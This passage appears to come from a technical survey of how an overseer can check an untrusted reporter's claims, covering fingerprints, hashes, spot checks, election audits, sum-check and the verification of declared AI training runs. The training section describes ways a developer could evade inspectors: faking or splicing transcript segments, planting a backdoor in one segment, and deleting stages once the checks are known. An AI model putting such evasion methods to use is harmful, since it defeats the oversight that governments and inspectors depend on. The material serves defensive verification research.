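For an error of one in a million, the code needs roughly twelve decimal digits. Six are enough only if the agency can't reverse the function. A similar limit applies if the bank and the client share a secret key but have no telephone. The key must contain at least 2 log(1/*ε*) − 2 bits of randomness, or 38 bits for the same error.

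### Picking the true message from a short list

A few trusted bits can also help recover a badly damaged message. Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can correct some errors. If there are too many errors, several messages may fit what arrived. A method called *list decoding* then returns a short list of candidates that includes the true message. In *List decoding with side information*, Guruswami (2003) asked how many extra bits the sender must send over a separate, error-free channel to single out the right one.

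The sender can draw a random point *r* and send it with the message's fingerprint at that point. The receiver computes the fingerprint of every candidate on the list at *r* and keeps those that match. Each wrong candidate matches with probability at most *n/p*, so with *L* candidates the chance that any wrong one matches is below *Ln/p*. To keep this under *ε*, *p* has to be about *Ln/ε*, which takes log *n* + log *L* + log(1/*ε*) bits. *Improved compression of network coding vectors using erasure decoding and list decoding* (2010) applies this to packet headers and gives an example where 30 bits of side information keep the probability of failure to one in 10,000.

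Randomness is essential here too. Guruswami proved that if a fixed rule must always identify the right message, the sender has to transmit essentially the whole message over the error-free channel. If the sender transmitted much less, some pair of messages that could appear on the same list would share a value. A random rule needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the message's length.

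The sender needs even fewer trusted bits per message if there are many messages to send. Nothing would get through a channel that could flip half the bits. Guruswami showed that if the channel can flip a smaller fraction, 1/2 − *γ*, then 2 log(1/*γ*) trusted bits per message plus a constant are enough on average, and that this is the best possible up to the constant. If the channel flips 49 per cent of the bits, 2 log(1/*γ*) is about 13, regardless of the length of the messages.

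*On Hash Functions and List Decoding with Side Information* (Das, 2007) points out that the method never returns a wrong message. The true message is on the list and always matches its own fingerprint, so if only one candidate matches, it must be the true one. If several match, the receiver reports failure and returns the list. This guarantee requires the true message to be on the list, as it is when a client has five conflicting ledgers and knows that one is accurate. If the ledgers come from five possible liars, all of them could be false and one could still match, although a false ledger has only a tiny chance of matching if its author fixed it before the draw.

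Guruswami and Wang (2011), in *Optimal rate list decoding via derivative codes*, used trusted bits in the decoding itself. Their sender encodes the message as a polynomial and uses the error-free channel to send the values of the polynomial and several of its derivatives at a random point. The receiver can then find the true message without computing the full list of candidates, which is the slowest step. Unlike a plain fingerprint, this side information helps the receiver repair a damaged message as well as recognise the right one.

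### Somebody trusted must read everything once

Although the code is only 40 bits, all these methods require something the overseer trusts to read the whole truth. This can take little work. The bank's program can start at zero, add *r^i* whenever customer *i* pays, and subtract it if the payment bounces, storing only *r* and the running value. But it can't skip an invoice, because a fingerprint of the other 999,999 entries would reveal nothing about the one it missed.

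The overseer may be able to do this reading itself. A company that moves its files to a cloud provider can compute a fingerprint as it uploads them, then delete its own copies and keep two 61-bit numbers. When it later downloads the files, it can use those numbers to check whether the provider changed them. A trusted recorder could similarly compute a fingerprint of an AI agent's actions as they happen.

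The authentication problem assumes that the sender is honest and that the message can be altered only in transit. But if the agency is the only party that knows who paid, the sender is also the potential liar. It can write a false ledger, compute a correct fingerprint of it, and read the code to the client over the telephone. The protocol would then show only that the ledger had arrived unchanged, not that it was true. The bounds of 20 and 40 bits therefore describe how few bits an honest witness needs to pass on what it knows, and they don't help an overseer who has no honest witness.

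The witness and the reporter must also describe the same facts in the same format. If the bank counts a part-payment as "paid" and the agency doesn't, a single part-paid invoice will make their fingerprints differ. Matching descriptions are easy to arrange for files and payment records, but a measurement such as night-time brightness could never match a government's GDP figures digit for digit.

### Public hashes and commitments

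Computer systems often use a fingerprint that needs no secret. A *cryptographic hash function* such as SHA-3 is a public rule that turns a file of any length into a short value, often of 256 bits. Huge numbers of files share each value, so the protection is only computational. A good hash function is *collision-resistant*, meaning nobody can find two files with the same value in any practical amount of time.

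The agency can therefore know the rule and the true ledger's hash and still be unable to use them. The bank can publish one value, and anybody can check any copy of the ledger against it as often as they like. Only those who know the secret point can use a secret fingerprint, and the fingerprint becomes useless for future reports once the point leaks.

A public hash has to be longer than a secret fingerprint. With an ideal 40-bit hash, the agency could find a false ledger that matches the true one after about 2^40, or a trillion, attempts, which is feasible. If it can also influence the true ledger, for instance by paying some invoices itself, it can search for any two ledgers that have the same hash, which takes only about 2^20, or a million, attempts. A 256-bit hash raises this figure to about 2^128, far more than any computer could make. Extra computing power doesn't improve the agency's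 chances against a secret polynomial fingerprint.

A public hash also lets the reporter make a commitment. The agency sends the client the hash of its ledger in January and the ledger itself in March. If it changes an entry in between, the hash won't match. The hash doesn't show that the ledger is true, since the agency can commit to a false one just as easily. If the ledger has to stay private until March, the agency should add a long random string to it before hashing. Otherwise, the client might guess the contents, which would be easy with four invoices and only 16 possible ledgers. A polynomial fingerprint can't serve as a commitment, because an agency that knows the point can find a second ledger with the same value.

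Collision resistance is an assumption, and some widely used hash functions have failed. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found practical collisions in one of them, MD5. AI systems have made such searches much easier. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, including Wang, 2026) describes how AI agents found collisions in weakened versions of the algorithm behind SHA-3. One result solved a public challenge, open since 2011, by finding two different 638-bit messages with the same 160-bit hash. This took about 2^49 steps, compared with a previous estimate of 2^80. The language models cost less than $1,000 for all 13 of the paper's results. SHA-3 itself remains unbroken, since the full standard scrambles its input in 24 rounds and the challenge version uses only six.

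In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any hash function is among them. They said the findings do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. An overseer who relies on a public hash should be ready to replace it, and to rehash old records while the old hash is still sound. No such discovery would affect the bound of *n/p* for a secret fingerprint, because that bound follows from the number of roots a polynomial can have.

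## Checking a few places chosen at random

A fingerprint works only if something trusted reads all of the true data. A spot check, such as phoning a few customers chosen at random, needs only a few trusted facts, but it is much more likely to catch a report with many false entries than one with few.

### The detection formula

Let *δ* be the share of entries in the ledger that are false. The client checks *q* entries, drawing each at random after the agency has handed the ledger over. A single check lands on a true entry, and so finds nothing, with probability 1 − *δ*. All *q* checks find nothing with probability (1 − *δ*)^*q*, so the client catches the lie with probability

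*1 − (1 − δ)^q*

| Share of entries that are false | 20 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 per cent | 18% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 per cent | 2% | 26% | 95% |
| one entry in a million | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

A 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 3/*δ* checks, and a 99 per cent chance takes about 4.6/*δ*.

The formula does not include the length of the ledger. If 1 per cent of entries are false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them in a ledger with a billion entries. In a ledger with 1,000 entries the chance rises slightly, to 97 per cent, provided the client never checks the same entry twice. The number of checks needed therefore depends on the share of entries that are false, and hardly at all on the length of the ledger. If the number of false entries is fixed, however,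 their share shrinks as the ledger grows, and the client needs more checks. To have an even chance of finding a single false entry in a ledger of a million, the client would have to check half the ledger.

The client needs more checks to allow for honest mistakes. If a careful agency gets one entry in 1,000 wrong, a client who makes 300 checks and rejects the ledger at the first mismatch will reject that agency's ledger 26 per cent of the time. The client could instead make 600 checks and allow two mismatches. It would then reject the careful agency's ledger about 2 per cent of the time, and accept a ledger with 1 per cent of false entries about 6 per cent of the time.

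### How redundancy makes small lies large

Encoding the ledger with an error-correcting code can remove the weakness against small lies, because the encodings of any two different ledgers differ in many places. The ledger's polynomial *X(r)* provides such a code if somebody lists its values at 1,111,112 points, modulo a prime larger than 1,111,112, instead of listing the million entries. Two different ledgers give polynomials that agree at no more than a million points, so their lists differ in at least a tenth of places, even if the ledgers differ in only one entry.

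Twenty checks of the encoded list catch any false ledger with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. In the plain ledger, the same 20 checks would find a single false entry about once in 50,000 attempts. If the encoded list has ten million points, false and true lists differ in at least 90 per cent of places, so one check is usually enough. If it covers every point modulo 2^61 − 1, a single check is almost certain to succeed. That check is the secret fingerprint described earlier, and nobody has to write out the full list to compute it.

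However, the client needs trusted access to the encoded truth, and phoning customers doesn't provide it. Each customer knows about one invoice, but each value in the encoded list depends on every invoice. As with a fingerprint, something trusted would have to read every payment record.

Encoding is more useful to an overseer who once held the true data. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes how a client can test whether an untrusted server still has a file without downloading it. The client challenges the server on randomly chosen blocks and keeps only a small, constant amount of data to verify the answers. If the server has lost 1 per cent of the blocks, a challenge covering 460 blocks will detect the loss 99 per cent of the time. The loss of a single block would usually go undetected. But if the client encodes the file before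 uploading it, so that any 90 per cent of the blocks are enough to rebuild it, the client only has to detect losses of more than 10 per cent, and 44 blocks are enough to do that 99 per cent of the time.

### Checking a report against itself

An overseer with no access to the truth can still test whether a report is consistent with itself. In a 1998 paper, Funda Ergün and colleagues introduced *spot-checkers*, programs that do this by reading only a small part of the report. One tests whether a long list is in order, such as a list of payments that should be sorted by date.

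Simple tests of whether a list is sorted can miss serious disorder. A client that compares a few randomly chosen pairs of neighbours would probably accept the list 500,001 to 1,000,000 followed by 1 to 500,000, because only one pair of neighbours is out of order, even though half the entries would have to move to sort the list. Comparing entries at random positions would expose that list quickly, but would probably miss the disorder in the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, where almost every pair is in the right order.

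The spot-checker picks a random position in the list and reads the value there. It then runs a binary search for that value, starting from the middle of the list and going left or right at each step as if the list were sorted. If the search ends anywhere other than the position it picked, the list is out of order.

An entry is *good* if the search for it succeeds. The searches for any two good entries separate at some point, where the search for the smaller value goes left and the search for the larger goes right (or one of them stops). The good entries are therefore in the right order among themselves. If the agency would have to change more than 1 per cent of the entries to put the list in order, more than 1 per cent must be bad, and each search has at least a 1 per cent chance of finding a bad one. By the detection formula, 300 searches detect such a list 95 per cent of the time. In a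 list of a million, the client reads about 20 entries per search, or about 6,000 in all.

The number of reads grows in proportion to (log *n*)/*ε*, where *n* is the number of entries in the list and *ε* is the tolerated share of misplaced ones. According to *Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line* (2018), Ergün and colleagues also proved that a method that only compares entries can't avoid the factor log *n*. The length of the report matters slightly here, since each search takes about 20 reads in a list of a million entries and about 30 in a list of a billion.

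#### When one false step is enough

Some lies require only one inconsistency. Suppose the client wants the total of all payments and asks the agency to write a running total beside each payment. The agency can inflate the final figure by adding $50,000 too much in one row. All the other rows still follow correctly from the ones before them, so 300 random checks would have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding the bad row.

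The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proof"), which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in two papers in 1992, shows that a better format always exists. According to *State of the Art Report*, a survey of verified computation by Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), a prover can encode the proof of any valid mathematical assertion so that a verifier needs to inspect only a constant number of points. The right proof of a true assertion always passes, while any purported proof of a false one fails with at least some fixed probability. If that probability is one half, 20 repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false assertion to about one in a million.

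Polynomials again provide the redundancy. Let *X* now be a polynomial whose value at each *i* from 1 to *n* is the *i*th payment, and let *T* be one whose value at *i* is the running total. The total is right if *T(i)* − *T(i − 1)* − *X(i)* equals zero at all *n* rows. By a standard fact of algebra, this happens exactly when the expression is a multiple of *Z(z)* = (*z* − 1)(*z* − 2)…(*z* − *n*). The agency therefore supplies a third polynomial, *Q*, and claims that

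*T(z) − T(z − 1) − X(z) = Q(z) · Z(z)*

for every *z*, including values far outside the ledger's rows. If even one row is wrong, no *Q* can make the two sides identical, and two different polynomials of limited degree agree at only a few points. The client picks a random *z* from a very large range, and the single bad row almost certainly shows up there. It must also run a separate spot check to make sure that the lists of values it reads really do come from polynomials of limited degree.

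The client still has to know *X(z)*, which depends on every payment. In the basic form of the theorem, the verifier reads the whole input, here the list of payments, but only a few places in the proof. A *probabilistically checkable proof of proximity* lets the verifier read only a few places in the input as well, but it establishes only that the input is close to one for which the claim is true. Neither form checks whether the payments are real, so a ledger in which every customer is imaginary could still have a valid proof that its total is correct.

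Spot-checkers and PCPs also assume that the report is fixed before the overseer looks at it. If the agency could invent each entry when the client asked for it, it could keep its answers consistent. A *hash tree* prevents this. The agency hashes each page of the report, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one short value, the *root*, remains. It sends the root to the client as a commitment. When the client later asks for a page, the agency must also send the hashes on the path to the root, only 20 for a million pages. If the agency has changed the page, it will not lead to the same root.

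The main obstacle in practice is the amount of work the prover must do. Woodcock and colleagues found that software had become orders of magnitude faster since the first attempts, but that in 2022 the work of producing proofs still limited it to fairly small computations.

### Election audits

Elections are the most developed example of spot checks against the world. Machines count the votes, and anyone who tampered with their software could change the result. If voters mark paper ballots, officials have a record that the software can't alter. The machine count is the report, the paper is the trusted source, and in a *risk-limiting audit* officials compare the two by hand on a random sample.

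Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, define the *risk limit* as the maximum chance that the audit will fail to detect a wrong outcome. It is a soundness error in which a report counts as false only if it names the wrong winner. If the first sample is inconclusive, the auditors draw more ballots, counting them all if necessary. A machine error therefore leads to more checking, and an honest result doesn't fail just because of an unlucky sample.

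The sample size depends on the *margin*, the difference between the two candidates' votes as a share of all ballots. It also depends on how much detail the machines report. A *polling* audit uses only the totals. A *ballot comparison* audit needs a record of how the machine read each ballot, and the auditors check whether randomly chosen records match the paper. These are Fuller and colleagues' estimates for a 5 per cent risk limit and a 90 per cent chance of finishing in one round:

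| Reported margin | Ballots to inspect with a record of every ballot | Ballots to inspect with totals only |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 263 | about 10,000 |
| 2% | 395 | about 22,000 |
| 1% | 1,020 | about 89,000 |
| 0.5% | 2,537 | about 354,000 |

The detection formula explains the middle column. Switching a vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so to turn a tie or a defeat into a reported win by 1 per cent, the machine must have misrecorded at least 0.5 per cent of the ballots. If honest records contained no errors, 598 checks would find at least one misrecorded ballot 95 per cent of the time. The estimate of 1,020 is higher mainly because it allows for a small rate of honest errors.

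If only totals are reported, the auditors have no individual records to check. They have to estimate the candidates' shares from the sample, and with a 1 per cent margin they must distinguish a 50.5 per cent vote for the winner from a tie. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin quadruples the number of ballots needed. *DiffSum* (2015) cites an approximate formula for this number under one polling method, 2 ln(1/*α*)/*m*², where *α* is the risk limit and *m* the margin. For a 1 per cent margin and a 5 per cent risk limit, it gives about 60,000 ballots. This is the average number needed, not the number that would be enough in nine audits out of ten.

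A false report can therefore be easier to detect when it is more detailed. If a machine reports only two totals, the auditors have to measure both themselves. To support the same false win with a report of ten million individual votes, the machine has to falsify at least 50,000 of them, and checking any one of those could reveal the error. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that this works only if the system has committed to its detailed records and linked them to identifiable pieces of paper. Otherwise, it could supply a matching record for whichever ballot the auditors picked.

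The report also has to be divided into parts small enough to check easily. After the 2024 presidential election, Georgia checked the machine's subtotals for batches of ballots by hand. Checking one subtotal means counting its whole batch, so officials had to examine 753,651 ballots for a race with a margin of 2.2 per cent, according to Fuller and colleagues.

#### Knowing what to sample from

A random sample can only include items on the list it is drawn from. An audit that samples records will never find a ballot that has no record, and sampling ballots instead will never turn up an invented record that has no ballot. The client in the ledger example faces the same risk if it picks customers from the agency's own list, because the agency may have left some out.

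One trusted number can close part of this gap. If a hand-checked count of the voters who signed in is no higher than the number of machine records, the machine can omit a ballot only by inventing a record to replace it. Auditors who draw an invented record will find no matching ballot and treat that as an error.

Auditors who draw ballots at random need to know how many are in each batch. Fuller and colleagues give an example in which one batch holds 49 ballots, all for the reported winner, and another holds 51, all for the loser. If somebody swaps the two sizes on the list of batches, auditors who choose batches in proportion to their listed size will see a 2 per cent lead for the wrong candidate. Officials can avoid this by counting the ballots in every batch by hand, but in California this would take nearly 14,000 hours, far longer than the audit.

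Fuller and colleagues propose combining a coarse trusted signal with a precise but untrusted report. Officials weigh or measure the stacks of paper, which gives each batch's size to within about 5 per cent. They reject any machine count outside that range, then choose some batches at random and count those exactly. If *p* is the share of reported ballots that lie in seriously misstated batches, the probability that *k* such counts all miss those batches is (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 3 per cent margin in California, officials would count about 21,000 ballots instead of 16 million. The rough sizes leave some doubt, so a comparison audit would have to inspect 836 ballots instead of 263, but the whole process would take about 32 hours.

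The audit depends on the paper ballots. If somebody replaced ballots in storage, the audit would confirm the result the replacements show. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* therefore recommends a separate *compliance audit*, which checks whether the paper trail is accurate enough to rely on.

### Declared AI training runs

Governments may one day want to check how companies train AI models, for example to enforce a ban on certain training data or a treaty limit on very large runs. Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps, each using a batch of data. From the outside, a permitted run looks much like a forbidden one, since both use the same chips. The developer can supply a full account of the run, but a developer that broke the rules has a reason to falsify it.

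Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check such an account:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip pauses it and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. It stores the hash where the developer can't change it.
2. The developer keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the settings, the data in order, and copies of the weights at regular intervals, called *checkpoints*. It commits to the transcript by giving inspectors the hashes.
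3. Inspectors choose chips at random, examine them for tampering, and read the logged hashes. For each one, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
4. On a computing cluster that both sides trust, the inspectors re-run randomly chosen segments of the transcript. They start from one checkpoint, train on the stated data, and see whether they arrive near the next.

The logged hashes are the trusted signal and the transcript is the report. The inspectors need the hashes because an internally consistent transcript could describe a run that never happened on those chips.

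Shavit's formula for the number of inspections is the detection formula, with *δ* as the chance that an inspected chip both took part in the forbidden run and logged a snapshot during it. For example, a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations might be spread over a year on 4,030 of a developer's 100,000 chips. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of logging at least one in a month. So *δ* is about 0.0403 × 0.95, or 3.8 per cent, and about 60 inspections a year give a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence. As with the ledger, smaller violations take more inspections to detect. A run the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which used about 400 times less computing, would require over 24,000.

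#### Re-running segments

An earlier proposal, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), also used a signed hash tree and let the verifier re-run all or part of the training. It assumed that the same data and settings always give the same weights. On real hardware, tiny rounding differences accumulate, so two honest runs gradually diverge. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a hash mismatch after re-running proves nothing. Inspectors have to compare the weights directly and allow a tolerance, which leaves a dishonest developer some room to cheat.

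Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured how well such checks work on small models. Their cheat stopped training early and filled the rest of the record with copied data. The overseer re-ran ten random 50-step segments and measured how far each result was from the claimed one, as a fraction of the distance the weights had moved. A segment that the cheat had never computed scored 1, and any segment that scored above the tolerance failed.

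| Share of the run that was fake | Predicted share of fake runs that pass | Measured share, across three types of model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | at most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure, 49 per cent, came from an image classifier for which 22 of 45 fake runs passed. In 21 of those runs, the ten draws missed the fake part. In the other, the overseer drew a segment with 35 genuine steps and 15 fake ones, but it passed because its score of 0.58 was under the tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance was that loose because this model's training was hard to reproduce exactly. The formula assumes that checking a false place always exposes it, which isn't true when the tolerance is loose.

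Nguyen and colleagues also tried three statistical detectors, which needed less computation than re-running and looked for anomalies in the training statistics that the developer reported. Given one fake and one honest run, the detectors rated the fake as more suspicious at most 56 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Re-running 29 segments would take a few seconds and have a 95 per cent chance of catching a run that was 10 per cent fake. The whole procedure still took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because the overseer trained a reference model of its own, partly to set the tolerance.

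#### What these checks miss

A developer who falsifies a single segment will probably get away with it. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, ten draws had only a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of hitting any particular segment, yet one segment may be enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A forger can also join genuine stretches of training with a few false steps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that random sampling is unlikely to find discrepancies that occur only at these rare transitions, and suggests running tests that need little computation on every segment instead. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes several, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights or in the model's error rate. These tests resemble the statistical detectors that the copied data fooled, so inspectors would need to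 use them alongside random checks.

The timing of the draws also matters. To save storage, a developer might commit to one stage of training at a time, learn which segments the overseer will check, and delete the rest. Nguyen and colleagues point out that once the developer has seen all ten draws, it knows that nobody will check the remaining stages and can fake them safely. The overseer could avoid this by checking each segment independently with a fixed probability. It should also confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the submitted model. Otherwise, the developer could show segments from an honest run and submit a model from a different run.

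Nobody has yet proved that a determined forger can't construct a transcript that passes. Shavit's method builds on *proof of learning*, a scheme in which trainers show that they own a model by documenting how they trained it, and researchers soon found ways to fool the original version. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger attacker, because the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Nguyen and colleagues did not test such forgers, and their largest models had about 500,000 weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates the approach as requiring research and development.

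Some newer designs change who does the re-running. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a company that customises a model for a client commits to hashes of intermediate results, and the client chooses which parts to repeat inside protected hardware. This keeps the model secret without a neutral cluster. Other designs avoid re-running altogether. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. According to the paper, an earlier system that proved every training step needed about 15 minutes per step for a fairly small image model. The newer method needs less computation because it proves a narrower claim, about properties of the finished model instead of the steps that led to it.

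A verifier can check a transcript only for a run that the developer has declared or a monitored chip has logged. Shavit's scheme therefore needs a complete register of who owns which chips, and it can't detect training on unregistered chips or runs too small to leave many snapshots. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the developer must later account for everything that passed through. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current drawn by a chip that was supposedly only answering users' requests but was also running short, hidden episodes of training. Such measurements contain far less detail than a transcript, but they also cover the hours for which the developer has declared nothing.

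## Questioning the reporter after it has committed to a claim

A client with a secret fingerprint can test a whole ledger, but it has to receive the ledger and read every entry. Often the client wants only one figure calculated from the data and would rather not handle the data again. The agency can instead commit to the figure and then answer a series of follow-up questions. Each answer commits the agency to a new claim that is easier to check than the previous one, until the client can check the last claim against a number it has kept.

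### The sum-check protocol

The main method of this kind is *sum-check*, which Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1990. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) adapts it to a client that sees the data once, as a stream, and can store very little.

Suppose the client has four customers, who make 3, 1, 0 and 2 payments during the year. The client sees each payment on its way to the agency but keeps no list. At the end of the year it wants the sum of the squares of these counts, which is 9 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 14. Database engineers call this number the self-join size, because joining the table of payments to itself by customer produces that many matching pairs. A client with little memory couldn't calculate it exactly without help, just as it couldn't calculate the median of a long list.

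The method again turns the data into a polynomial. Label the customers 00, 01, 10 and 11, and treat the two digits as variables. Only one polynomial of degree at most one in each variable takes the values 3, 1, 0 and 2 at these four points:

*f(x₁, x₂) = 3 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂*

Before the first payment, the client draws a secret point, say (2, 4). It then keeps a running total, adding 3 for each payment by customer 00, −4 for customer 01, −6 for customer 10 and 8 for customer 11. These weights are computed from the secret point, so customer 01's weight, for instance, is (1 − 2) × 4. After all six payments, the total is 3×3 − 4 + 2×8 = 21, which equals *f*(2, 4). The client has stored three numbers (2, 4 and 21), and the 21 is a fingerprint of the data.

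An honest exchange goes like this:

1. The agency claims that the sum is 14. It also sends the polynomial *g₁(X) = f(X, 0)² + f(X, 1)²*, which works out as 10*X*² − 16*X* + 10. The client checks that *g₁*(0) + *g₁*(1) = 10 + 4 = 14.
2. The client reveals the first half of its secret, the number 2. Since *g₁*(2) = 18, the agency now has to defend the claim that *f*(2, 0)² + *f*(2, 1)² = 18. It sends *g₂(Y) = f(2, Y)²*, or 36*Y*² − 36*Y* + 9, and the client checks that *g₂*(0) + *g₂*(1) = 9 + 9 = 18.
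3. The client keeps the other half of its secret, the number 4, to itself. It calculates *g₂*(4) = 441 and compares this with the square of its stored 21, which is also 441. It accepts.

Now suppose the agency claims 15. It can't send the true *g₁*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 14, so it has to invent a polynomial whose values there add up to 15. The right-hand column shows one way it might continue.

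| Step | Agency claims 14 | Agency claims 15 |
|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | 10*X*² − 16*X* + 10 | 10*X*² − 15*X* + 10 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Its value at the revealed number, 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Second polynomial | 36*Y*² − 36*Y* + 9 | 36*Y*² − 34*Y* + 9 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 9 + 11 = 20 |
| Its value at the secret number, 4 | 441 | 449 |
| The client's stored number, squared | 441 | 441 |

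The first lie commits the agency to a value of 20 when the true value is 18, so it has to lie again in the second polynomial. Both lies pass the checks on the values at 0 and 1, but the last comparison uses a stored number that the agency has never seen and can't influence. Without it, the client could check only that the agency's answers agreed with one another.

### The chance of a lucky lie

A real run does all of this arithmetic modulo a large prime *p* and draws each coordinate of the secret point at random from 0 to *p* − 1. The prime also has to be larger than any plausible answer, because 14 and 14 + *p* are equal modulo *p*.

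The agency goes undetected if its false polynomial matches the true one at the number the client reveals next. For example, modulo 101, it could send 48*X*² − 4*X* + 36. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 116, which leaves a remainder of 15, as the false claim requires. If the client reveals 2, the value there is 220, which leaves the true remainder of 18. The agency can then answer every later question honestly and pass.

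A false polynomial of degree two can agree with the true one at no more than two of the 101 points, so this trick works with probability at most 2/101 in each round and at most 4/101 over both rounds. In general, the soundness error is at most the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomials, divided by *p*. Numbering a million customers takes 20 binary digits, so there are 20 rounds. With *p* = 2^61 − 1, the error is at most 40/*p*, or about 2 in 10^17, however much computing power the agency has.

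The client stores only 21 numbers for this (the 20 coordinates of its secret point and the value of *f* there), or 1,281 bits. The agency sends 60 numbers in all.

#### Why the secret serves only once

By the end of the exchange, the agency knows every coordinate of the secret point except the last. If the client used the same point for another question about the same data, the agency would know in advance that the first coordinate was 2. It could then send a false polynomial that matches the true one at 2, like the lucky one above, and pass with certainty.

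Cormode and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. The client can ask several questions in parallel, one round at a time, revealing each coordinate only after the agency has committed to that round's answers to every question. Or it can store a separate secret for each question it might ask later. It must create these secrets before the data go past, and for a ledger of a million yes/no entries, 780 secrets would take about as much memory as the ledger itself.

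Thaler describes methods that use fully homomorphic encryption to make a secret reusable. This kind of encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The client then has to assume that the agency can't break the encryption, which plain sum-check doesn't require.

#### Other questions the client can ask

The same exchange works for sums of cubes or higher powers, and for the total paid by any range of customers, even if the client chooses the range after the data have passed. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum's more general method covers any calculation that can be arranged in a reasonably small number of layers of simple operations. The agency first claims a final answer. A version of sum-check turns this into a claim about the layer below at one random point. This step is repeated for each layer until the claim is about the data, and the client checks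 that claim against its stored value.

*Streaming Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Cormode, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2023) states that every known proof for streaming data relies on either sum-check or a tool called polynomial evaluation, which lets a client recover data that it saw but didn't keep. Suppose the client wants to know whether customer 417,203 paid. That customer's entry is the value of *f* at a known point. The client sends the agency a straight line through this point and its secret point, and the agency replies with 21 numbers that specify the polynomial *f* follows along that line. If this polynomial gives the stored value at the secret point, the client reads off the customer's entry. The agency doesn't know which of the line's other points is the secret one, so a false reply passes with probability about 20/*p*.

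These methods also have to be practical for an honest reporter. In tests by Cormode, Thaler and Yi, an ordinary processor running the reporter's side of sum-check handled about 20 million items a second, and the client's memory and the proof each stayed under one kilobyte even for gigabytes of data. When they altered parts of the proof, the client detected every change.

### What the client loses if it cannot reply

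Suppose the agency can send only one message and the client can't answer. In the four-customer example, the agency could still send *g₁*, but the client would have to confirm by itself that *g₁*(2) = 18. To do that, it would need to have stored both *f*(2, 0) = −3 and *f*(2, 1) = 3, whose squares add up to 18. With a million customers in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, the client would have to store 1,000 such values, and the agency's message would contain 1,999 numbers.

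No single-message method can do much better. For the median, as described earlier, the amount of help times the amount of trusted memory must be at least of order *n* (for a million items, about 1,000 of each, for example). The same limit holds for computing sums of squares, finding the most frequent items, and looking up one entry. A reporter who knows the data in advance can get round the limit for the median but, Thaler notes, not for sums of squares or frequent items.

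The limit no longer holds if the client sends even a single reply. The table shows what sum-check requires for a million customers, depending on how many messages the agency sends. The client reveals one coordinate between each message and the next.

| Messages from the agency | Numbers the client keeps as the data pass | Numbers the agency sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 1,999 |
| 2 | 3 | 3,998 |
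| 3 | 4 | 597 |
| 6 | 7 | 114 |
| 20 | 21 | 60 |

The product of the two quantities falls from about two million to 12,000 with one reply, and to about 800 with five. With about log *n* rounds, both quantities are *polylogarithmic*, meaning they grow only as a power of log *n*. A thousand times as many customers would add only ten rounds.

More rounds also make the honest reporter's work easier. In tests by Cormode, Thaler and Yi, the reporter needed minutes to prepare a single-message proof for about four million possible items, but 0.2 seconds for one with many rounds. The client's speed differed much less, at 35 million items a second for the single message and 21 million for many rounds. The advantage of the single message is that the client never has to reveal its secret.

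The number *n* in these limits counts the items that could occur, which may be far more than the number that do. For example, the current format allows 2^128 internet addresses. In *Annotations for Sparse Data Streams*, Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues (2018) designed single-message methods in which the amounts of help and memory depend mainly on the number of items that occur. For the sum of squares with a million such items, the help and the memory are each about 10,000 numbers, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is ten times as much as when all the possible items occur, but still feasible.

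### Accepting a claim that is close to true

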